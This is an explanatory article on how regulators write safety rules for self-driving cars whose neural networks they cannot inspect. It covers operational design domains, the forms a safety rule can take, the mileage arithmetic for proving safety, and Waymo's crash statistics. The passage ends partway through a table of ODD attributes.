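# How regulators set safety rules for AI systems they cannot inspect: the case of self-driving vehicles

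## What a regulator can and cannot see in a self-driving vehicle

A self-driving vehicle steers, accelerates, brakes and monitors the traffic around it without a person doing so. Engineers worked on the idea for decades, and the public can now hail paid rides in these cars in several American cities. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, leads the business. The company says its cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

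Much of the software in self-driving cars is learned. Engineers train neural networks, which are large arrays of adjustable numbers (the weights), on recorded and simulated driving until the outputs are good enough, instead of writing rules for what a cyclist looks like or when to yield to one. A regulator then has to decide whether to allow the car on public roads, and it cannot decide this by reading the software.

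The automated driving system, or ADS, is the part of the vehicle that does the driving. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, with or without someone in the driver's seat. This excludes ordinary cruise control, which helps a driver who stays in charge. The usual scale for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, and has six levels. Level 0 means no automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists a human driver. At Level 3, it does all the driving, but a person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its operating limits, and a Level 5 system could drive anywhere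 a human could. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as ADS. The level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, and it depends on the role the designers intended, so a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver. Brookings' *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* notes that Waymo's taxis are Level 4.

A Level 4 system's operational design domain (ODD) covers the roads, areas, speeds, weather and times in which the ADS may drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather. The vehicle's fallback is what it does when it leaves its ODD or when something breaks, which is usually to slow down and stop somewhere safe.

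### One decision, from sensor to brake

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described a hard situation for a self-driving system to the newsletter Understanding AI for its article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. An object appears from behind a parked car, and milliseconds matter. A car travelling towards a child at 30 miles per hour, for example, would cover about 1.3 metres every tenth of a second.

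Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company's cars process sensor data. Laser scanners (lidar) measure the shape and distance of objects, cameras capture colour and detail, and radar tracks speed. A neural network called the sensor fusion encoder combines their data. It produces a list of objects, which a person could read, and "embeddings", long strings of numbers that carry information to the next network but that a person cannot interpret. A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, checks the camera images for unusual situations, such as a vehicle on fire. Both networks feed a decoder that predicts where everyone nearby will move and generates a trajectory, the path the car should follow. A separate onboard validation layer checks the trajectory before controllers turn it into steering and braking. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and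 AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) judge that AI plays a smaller part in this last step than in perception and planning.

Suppose Waymo handed an inspector everything. The program code would show how the networks multiply and add, but the same code drives differently with different weights, and the weights are only numbers. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) write in *What's Really Different with AI?* that AI models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, which makes them too complex for engineers to understand without indirect methods. They add that these models are highly nonlinear, so a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal. The inspector could feed in the recording of this child at this junction and find out exactly how the car would respond. But nobody has yet recorded the next junction, where the sun is low and the child wears a costume,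 and the car's response at this one is a poor guide to what it will do there.

In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude that nobody should yet expect formal mathematical proofs of safety for systems as complex as self-driving vehicles. They doubt that such proofs are even a coherent goal, since engineers use learned software when the relationships involved are too complex to write down. They also note that further training changes a network's weights and therefore its behaviour, so earlier validation no longer holds once its maker adapts it to a new task.

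Neural networks are only part of the problem. Nolte and colleagues argue that a large share of it comes from the open road itself. Developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet there, and that would be just as true if the car ran on hand-written, perfectly legible rules.

Makers disagree about how much of the driving to leave to a single network. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar, and Axios observed that a higher bar would also suit Waymo, which has the longest record. Waymo's alternative is only partly transparent. Its validation layer tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, which can be stated in words, but Waymo describes the layer as AI-based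 too.

### Secrecy, learned internals and a shortage of skill

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three reasons an outsider may fail to understand an algorithm: its owner keeps it secret, the outsider lacks the technical knowledge, or machine learning at scale is hard for anyone to follow. Burrell was writing about spam filters and credit scores, but the distinction also applies to self-driving cars, and it matters because each problem has a different remedy.

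Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, at least in principle. California requires a manufacturer to describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but the state's DMV asks only for an outline of the "non-proprietary" aspects of the system's design. A legislature could remove that restriction, though whether regulators should have inside access is still disputed.

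No statute can make a system's learned internals understandable to a regulator, because a maker can disclose only what it has. Even Waymo, which employs experts in these systems, concedes in its blog post that it is hard to understand how full end-to-end systems reach their decisions.

The regulator's own capacity also limits what it can see. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency, had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, up from 675 the year before (Fortune, 2025), and their work covers everything from crash-test dummies to drunk driving. Ionescu (2025), in *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous*, relayed Washington Post reporting that the agency was losing almost half of the team that oversees autonomous vehicles to dismissals in February 2025. A spokesman replied that NHTSA had kept the positions critical to its mission and was still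 considerably larger than four years earlier. Both accounts can be true, and total headcount is a poor measure of how many staff can evaluate a neural network. A better clue is that in March 2026, after Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles, NHTSA (2026) told Congress it was finalising "introductory" research into the AI techniques in these vehicles.

More money and staff would help regulators, as would outside expertise. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* says the department may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case. But even a fully staffed agency with complete access to Waymo's files would still face the difficulty of interpreting the model's weights.

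### Ruling on what anyone can observe

A regulator can see only external facts: the weather, the road, the car's speed and path, and whether it hit anything. Regulators therefore use conditional rules, which permit driving only while stated conditions hold and specify what must happen when they do not. Under one hypothetical rule, an ADS may drive only while visibility is at least 150 metres, and must keep to a speed from which it can stop within the distance its sensors cover. If visibility drops below 150 metres, it must leave the traffic lane and stop.

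The visibility figure is the condition, the speed limit is the required behaviour, and the vehicle must stop if the condition fails. A roadside inspector could check compliance with instruments, without knowing anything about embeddings.

California requires the manufacturer to name the operational design domain (ODD) and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the disclosed area. The manufacturer must also list restricted conditions, such as snow, fog and black ice, and describe how the vehicle will react to them. The weakness is that the car may have to recognise these conditions using the same sensors and learned software that the rule is supposed to keep in check. A person on the pavement can easily see fog, but a car that fails to detect it will keep driving as if it were within its permitted conditions. The California DMV evidently knows about this weakness, since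 it also asks how the vehicle identifies weather bad enough to require a stop.

### Three forms of safety rule

Regulators of all kinds of products have three standard ways to write a safety rule. They can prescribe a design, a measured result, or the way the firm manages risk.

NHTSA's requirement that cars have rear-view mirrors is a design rule. In *Transportation Safety Best Ensured by Performance Goals, Not Micromanaging*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that favours lighter regulation, complains that the rule prevents carmakers from replacing mirrors with cameras that show more. This illustrates a general trade-off, since design rules are easy to check but become outdated as technology improves. It is also hard to know what a design rule for learned software would prescribe, beyond perhaps a list of sensors. The distinction between design rules and other forms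 of rule can also be unclear. A US court remarked in *Wood v. General Motors* (1988) that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights.

A braking test shows how well a measured-result rule can work. Suppose the law says that a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour (27.8 metres per second) must stop within 70 metres on a dry, level track. Stopping distance under steady braking is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car must slow by at least 27.8² ÷ (2 × 70), or about 5.5 metres per second every second. A technician can check whether the car complies by braking and measuring the distance, without knowing what kind of brakes it has. The result also applies to other speeds. With the same deceleration, the car will stop from 80 kilometres per hour in about 45 metres, so no one needs to test that speed separately.

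Test results for driving decisions do not generalize that way. A car that brakes for a dummy pedestrian at one speed may not brake for a real one in a long coat because, as Nolte and colleagues explain, small differences in the input can produce large differences in the output. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, conventional vehicle rules set a test with a few conditions and define a pass only for those. Newer European rules for automated driving state requirements across a whole range of conditions, do not limit the possible test cases, and let authorities retest vehicles already in production. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to the test, but it also gives up the clear pass or fail that the 70-metre line provides.

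The remaining form, management-based regulation, requires a company to have procedures for finding and reducing risks, and the regulator checks that the company follows them. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that this suits AI better than fixed prescriptions, which they consider unrealistic for the technology. They compare it to a leash, which protects people only if someone keeps a firm grip on the handle. Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, also prefers this approach and calls on agencies to build up their capacity in data science, because machine-learning systems vary so much and keep changing. Regulators therefore don't have to interpret a model's weights, but they do need expert staff, who are in short supply. Auditors also see minutes, risk registers and incident reports, and a firm can keep all of these in good order and still deploy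 a system that drives badly.

California's April 2026 rules require both 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles and a structured safety case, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The safety case must describe the firm's safety management system, with examples of incidents the firm detected and how it handled them.

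### Who gives permission

In Europe, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may register one. The European Union's framework law refers to detailed technical acts, including one from 2022 on fully automated vehicles, and to UN regulations, which countries share so that requirements match across markets. The June 2026 regulations on automated driving are among these UN regulations. Japan also approves vehicle types before sale.

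In the United States, by contrast, a car can go on sale without the regulator's approval. NHTSA issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets them. Checks come after the car goes on sale, and the manufacturer must recall a vehicle that has a safety defect. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* stresses that this applies even if nobody has been hurt. The centre considers this a sensible balance between firm standards for established technology and oversight for fast-moving technology.

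Federal safety standards, which NHTSA wrote for cars with a person at the controls, hardly address how an automated vehicle drives. The three rulemakings in NHTSA's March 2026 report would adapt the rules on lighting, on wipers and defrosters, and on the gear shift to vehicles without manual controls. These changes are useful, but none of them affects whether the car will brake for a child. California's form requires manufacturers to certify that the automated driving system meets federal standards, "if any". A bill before Congress would require safety cases nationally and override state rules on design, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). In June 2026, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still called the path to a comprehensive federal framework uncertain.

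States fill the gap unevenly, with California testing applicants strictly and Arizona and Texas being more permissive, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads and under what conditions (its operational design domain, or ODD). It grants a deployment permit once the manufacturer has supplied the required information and certifications and the department is satisfied that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. For driverless service, it also reviews a passenger safety plan that covers how riders find the right car, how they reach a human, and what happens if a stranger threatens them.

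Waymo's latest expansion went through both agencies. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved new parts of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo submitted its revised passenger plan to the commission in January 2026. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. Commission staff asked Waymo for more information about unaccompanied minors and rider safety during disruptions, then approved the plan on 14 August 2026, nearly nine months after the DMV's decision. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) treated the protest about the trolley tracks as outside the scope of the review, because the DMV decides whether the vehicles can operate safely on public roads and had already approved the expansion.

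## Setting the safety target and counting the miles needed to prove it

California's DMV issues a deployment permit once a manufacturer satisfies it that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, but that standard doesn't specify how many crashes are too many. Of two other targets in use, one requires the ADS to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the other requires it to crash less often than the average driver. The choice between these two makes little difference for a car that hardly ever crashes, but it matters a great deal for a car that is safer overall and still fails in some situation that a person would handle.

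### What each target counts as failure

A hypothetical fleet drives 100 million miles and has five crashes in which someone is seriously hurt or killed. Human drivers on the same streets would have had about 21, at the rate Waymo uses for its cities. In two of the fleet's five crashes, the car drove at normal speed into floodwater that any attentive person would have noticed.

Against the average driver this fleet passes easily, with 76% fewer serious crashes. The floodwater is irrelevant, because only the total counts.

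A competent and careful driver does not drive into a flood, so the fleet has failed twice if the target is a standard of conduct. A regulator could also read the target as a crash rate, which the fleet might well meet. That would be hard to check, because nobody keeps figures on how many miles careful people drive.

Under the unreasonable-risk target, the answer depends on what the maker could have foreseen and fixed. Waymo makes the absence of unreasonable risk the main goal of its safety case. It breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and checks the evidence against them before it deploys. The risk from floodwater could then have its own limit, and good driving at junctions would not make up for exceeding it. This is probably the best of the three targets for catching a specific defect, but the company itself initially decides what is reasonable.

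In practice, single crashes have mattered more than averages. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US, note in *Rise of the machines* that these two crashes were enough to shut down both programmes.

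Supporters of the average-driver target argue that delaying deployment also kills people. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which releasing a system only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for a much better one. Critics object that the average includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported that Waymo had met the human standard but called that standard "way too low".

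### Britain's Act and its unfinished statement

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads safer than they would have been without them. The Act defines travelling "safely" as travelling to "an acceptably safe standard". This definition is close to circular, so the statement has to supply nearly all of the standard's content.

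The statement does not yet have legal effect. Both Houses of Parliament must approve it before the minister can authorise any vehicle under the Act. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) and took comments until 9 September (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). Salisbury (2026) still described the statement as a draft on 27 November, in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*.

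The Act permits a standard above that of the careful driver, but the department chose "equivalent". It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the UN regulation on automated driving would delay deployment. The UN regulation requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", as well as evidence that a system is free from unreasonable risk. When the previous British government consulted on the careful-driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

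The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Collision statistics would also come too late, because the minister has to decide before many of the cars are on the road.

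The draft instead lists ten principles of behaviour, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That is a big inference to make about vehicles driven by neural networks. An examiner can watch a learner for 40 minutes and infer a good deal about the rest of that person's driving, because people who can see one cyclist can generally see the next, but nobody can assume this of a neural network. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach to automated lane keeping, using as its standard a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

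Two of the principles address failures that an average can hide. Under Principle 6, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a fleet could not offset extra injuries to cyclists with fewer injuries to motorists. Under Principle 10, any comparison with human drivers should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers in comparable places. The department also suggests that its list of behaviours could help a minister judge a single collision after deployment. Britain could therefore judge the imaginary fleet in the flood unsafe, whatever its crash rate.

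### How far a car must drive without a crash

Suppose a regulator does want a number. The simplest evidence is a clean record, and the arithmetic for it is short.

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). This chance falls as the rate rises, and the 95% upper limit on the rate is the value at which it reaches 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 ÷ n. Since ln 20 is about 2.996, the upper limit after n miles without a crash is about 3/n.

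If a car completes the 50,000 test miles of one of California's phases without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate is 3 ÷ 50,000, or 60 crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in Waymo's cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets, so a car with a clean record could still crash about 15 times as often as people do. An average human driver would have an 82% chance of driving that far without a police-reported crash. A 50,000-mile test may well reveal major faults, but it cannot establish that a car is safer than a human driver.

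Rarer events take more miles of driving to test. In the 2016 paper *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated the distance needed for deaths. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The table applies the same calculation to less severe events.

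| Event | Human rate per million miles | Source of the rate | Miles needed with no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 4.06 | Teoh and colleagues | 0.74 million |
| Police-reported crash with an injury | 1.49 | Teoh and colleagues | 2.0 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | Waymo | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | Kalra and Paddock | 275 million |

These are minimum distances, and a good system would often have at least one event before completing them. A car twice as safe as a human would average 1.5 events over the distance in the table and have only a 22% chance of having none. For a car ten times as safe, that chance would be 74%. A regulator who doesn't want to reject good systems has to tolerate some events and ask for more miles. With one event, the upper limit on the event rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with two, to 6.3/n. Estimating a death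 rate to within 20% either way takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

### Starting with some confidence

Engineers simulate a self-driving car, test it on tracks and review its design before it drives on a public road. The 3/n rule leaves out this evidence, but Bayesian methods let a regulator count it. The regulator uses it to set an initial degree of confidence in the car's safety (the prior), then revises that confidence as the car accumulates miles.

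An optimistic prior can make the result too optimistic. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents a new variant of conservative Bayesian inference, a method designed to avoid this. The assessor commits only to a modest claim, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

As a simplified example, suppose earlier evidence has made a regulator 90% confident that the ADS kills people at no more than a tenth of the human rate. On a pessimistic reading, there is a 90% chance that its rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate, where it is hardest to rule out. The odds that the car is safer than a human driver therefore start at 9 to 1. To be 95% confident, the regulator needs odds of 19 to 1, so the odds must grow by a factor of 2.11.

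Each mile without a death changes the odds slightly, by a factor that depends on the gap between the two rates, 0.981 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance needed is (ln 2.11 ÷ 0.981) × 100 million miles, or about 76 million miles, a little over a quarter of the RAND figure.

The saving depends on starting at 90%, though. A regulator who starts at 50% needs 300 million miles, more than if they had ignored the prior evidence and used 3/n. One who starts at 95% needs no road miles. If one death occurs during testing, a regulator who started at 90% needs about 311 million miles, so most of the saving disappears.

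*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. But according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining confidence in a safety-critical system before it operates. A Bayesian calculation cannot supply the missing evidence, but it does make the regulator write down how much they are relying on the maker's other evidence, which seems a real advantage over leaving it unstated.

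### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo is the only company with enough public mileage to try the statistical approach. It counts rider-only miles, those driven with no human driver in the car, and compares its crash rate with a human benchmark, the rate at which people crash on comparable roads.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million of these miles up to the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had. Its data now run to the end of June and cover 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The reductions are now 95% for crashes with a serious injury or worse, 82% for crashes in which any airbag deployed, and 82% for crashes with any reported injury.

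Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company running an ADS. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Crash rates vary a lot within a city, so it weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars do most of their driving. It counts crashes regardless of fault and grades each by the worst injury to anyone involved, in or outside the Waymo.

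It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which gives a different rate. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A fleet's own records always count the second way. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so a fleet with an average record would look much worse than average if it were compared with the lower number.

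The serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes and a reduction of 94.8%, which works out at 3 crashes against an expected 58. Two happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer crashes in the March figures, which works out at 3 against an expected 48. So the count did not rise while the fleet drove roughly another 50 million miles. It could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash "unknown" rather than serious until it has the police report.

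Chance could easily have produced one or seven crashes instead of three. By the standard Poisson calculation for rare events, a count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Against 58 expected crashes, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. The March counts give 82% to 99%. The range for crashes with any injury is narrower, 79% to 85%, because there are many more of them, about 183 against 1,024 expected. Chance alone does not explain any of these reductions, so if they are misleading, the problem must be in the comparison itself.

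### An outside check

Teoh and colleagues tested the comparison with a different method. They took the crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and read the descriptions of the remaining 977 incidents. For each, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known company's name. If at least two of the three researchers did not agree, all three discussed the incident. They counted the "maybes" as reportable, which makes the company's safety record look worse.

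Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The results vary by type of crash and by city. Waymos rear-ended other cars 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers rear-ended Waymos only 40% less often, a difference that could be chance. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven very little, its rate was 3% higher. Its estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the estimate was based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's newer and larger count is 9 cyclist injury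 crashes, compared with 65 expected of human drivers.

IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". IIHS researchers added that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a deployment safe.

### Which human drivers, on which streets

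The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. This adjustment explains nearly all of the difference between the two sources in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it only raises 1.27 to 1.87.

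Geography probably explains the rest of the difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, while Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is better, since it would be unfair to compare a car in downtown traffic with commuters on suburban avenues. But the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports for San Francisco therefore depends heavily on a model. Compared with the lower human rate, with no correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be a reduction of about 47%.

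The correction for unreported crashes matters less across all the cities combined. Without it, the 82% reduction in injury crashes falls to about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the serious-injury and airbag benchmarks, so if some of those crashes also go unreported, the published figures understate the reductions.

A harder objection is that the average driver is the wrong benchmark. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change the current level of danger, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. In simulation, it also compares its software with an ideal driver who is unimpaired and attentive, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. An insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed the objection by adding a stricter benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily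 injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

The counts also allow a rough comparison with careful drivers. At the pessimistic end of the range, Waymo's 3 serious crashes imply a long-run average of 8.8. The average driver's figure is 58, so the average driver has at least 6.6 times as many. Waymo's cars would therefore be safer than careful drivers too, unless careful drivers are more than 6.6 times as safe as average ones. Careful drivers may not be that much safer, but no one has measured the difference. This comparison also covers only crash rates, so it would not satisfy a regulator who judges conduct.

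Who was at fault in a crash is limited evidence of how the vehicles drive. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes, might have been in another 5, and was not in the remaining 54. Understanding AI looked at 45 of the most serious crashes from a period ending in mid-2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was one in which a wheel came off. Waymo does not publish its own view on fault, which it regards as a legal question.

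None of these figures covers freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data took place. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Its cities also get little or no snow, and it cannot adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) cautions that American results would not necessarily carry over to London's complex road network. Teoh and colleagues give a similar caution about applying the results to new cities or other companies. British officials cite Waymo's results in their consultation, but principle 10 of their draft would require a comparison with sober, attentive British drivers, which Waymo has not published.

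### Empty cars, missing crashes and the company's own numbers

A robotaxi driving to a pickup has no one inside who could be injured in a crash. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people in the car.

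Waymo's injury figures look better because some of its cars are empty when they crash. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%, the same reduction as for injury crashes. This response is convincing and suggests that the effect of empty cars is small.

Empty miles also add traffic, which matters for the British Act's other aim, that roads should be safer than they would have been. Waymo's vehicles have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so its service reduces injuries overall only if at least 18% of its miles replace miles that someone would otherwise have driven. Even if half its miles are empty, the share is probably well above 18%, unless most riders would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home.

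Waymo leaves some crashes out of the comparison, for example when one of its cars stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, because police records do not count a vehicle that nobody touched. This keeps the two sides consistent, but it omits some crashes caused by unexpected stopping, which is one of the complaints people have about these cars.

Waymo's staff designed the method and Waymo supplies the mileage. Waymo points out that journals have peer-reviewed the method, that federal law requires the crash reports, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The mileage is the weakest part of the evidence, because no national rule requires companies to report it and IIHS also had to use Waymo's figures. But the IIHS result would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles while publishing 50 million. A more practical concern is that other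 operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody can do this calculation for them.

### Too few deaths to count

Waymo counts deaths in its serious-injury category and does not yet compare them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. That could be chance, because average drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance, and would have none about a third of the time.

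Waymo's 271 million miles are just becoming enough to test whether its fatal crash rate is below the human rate. At the human rate in the IIHS data, about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, we would expect 6 over that distance. (This rate is higher than RAND's 1.09 because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, while RAND counted deaths.) By the limits given earlier, zero or one fatal crash would put Waymo below the human rate with 95% confidence, but two would not quite be enough. In the meantime, Waymo relies on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran this study on its own software. The study also covers only crashes that human drivers get into, and the software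 might get into other kinds.

### Whether a software update resets the count

The 3/n rule assumes a constant rate. That assumption may not hold across 271 million miles driven by many successive versions of the software, since retraining can change how a car drives. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* takes the strict position that road testing supports a reliability claim only if the same version of the software did the driving.

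Waymo replies that its fleet has grown so fast that recent versions account for most of the miles, and that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part to analyse. It notes that researchers also pool versions when they study automatic emergency braking, and even combine systems from different manufacturers. To judge whether a new release is safe, Waymo relies instead on its pre-release tests and safety case, and later uses the crash record to check whether those work.

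This is fair, but a pooled average is slow to show a bad release. Suppose an update made serious crashes ten times as frequent, at 0.11 per million miles instead of 0.011. At the 4 million miles a week that Alvarez reports, the fleet would have a serious crash about every 16 days. After four weeks the pooled reduction would have slipped from 95% to about 92%, a change few people would notice. The bad release would also meet the average-driver target, because its serious-crash rate would still be half the human rate.

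A regulator could instead ask for separate safety evidence for each software version. At that weekly mileage, a version would need three and a half weeks without a serious crash to show that its serious-crash rate is lower than the human rate. Showing the same for deaths would take about 16 months without one, based on RAND's figure of 275 million miles, and the company could not change the software during that time.

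Assessors can give partial credit for miles driven before a software update, rather than discarding them or counting them in full. Zhao and colleagues tracked how often Waymo's test drivers had to take over during 51 months of updates, and fitted models of how reliability changes over time. But reliability may not improve with every release, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that a trend is not enough and that each version needs some road testing. More recent work, cited in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), uses driving from before a change to predict reliability after it. That prediction again depends on how confident the assessor already is that the software is free of faults.

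## Limiting where and when the vehicle may drive

No company has driven enough miles to show that its cars are safe on every road and in all weather. Regulators deal with this by limiting permits to certain streets, hours and conditions, so a company has to show only that its cars are safe within those limits. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of the limits.

Suppose a company drives 50,000 test miles without a crash, 500 of them in heavy rain. By the 3/n rule, the car's crash rate in heavy rain could be as high as 6 per thousand miles, about 1,500 times the rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities. In all other conditions, the upper limit is about 15 times the human rate. If the car is banned from heavy rain, the company no longer has to claim that it is safe there, a claim with almost no evidence behind it. The ban doesn't improve the car's driving or add to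 the evidence for other conditions.

### The conditions a limit can name

"Bad weather" is too vague for a permit, so standards bodies have drawn up lists of conditions that a limit can refer to. Khastgir (2020) wrote one of these, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, for the British standards body BSI. It contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023). BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying ISO 34503.

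Both standards sort conditions into scenery (fixed features), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (things that move). The table gives the main attributes as Khastgir lists them.

| Attribute | What a limit can specify |
|---|---|
| Zones | Geofenced areas, school zones, places where tall buildings or trees block positioning signals |
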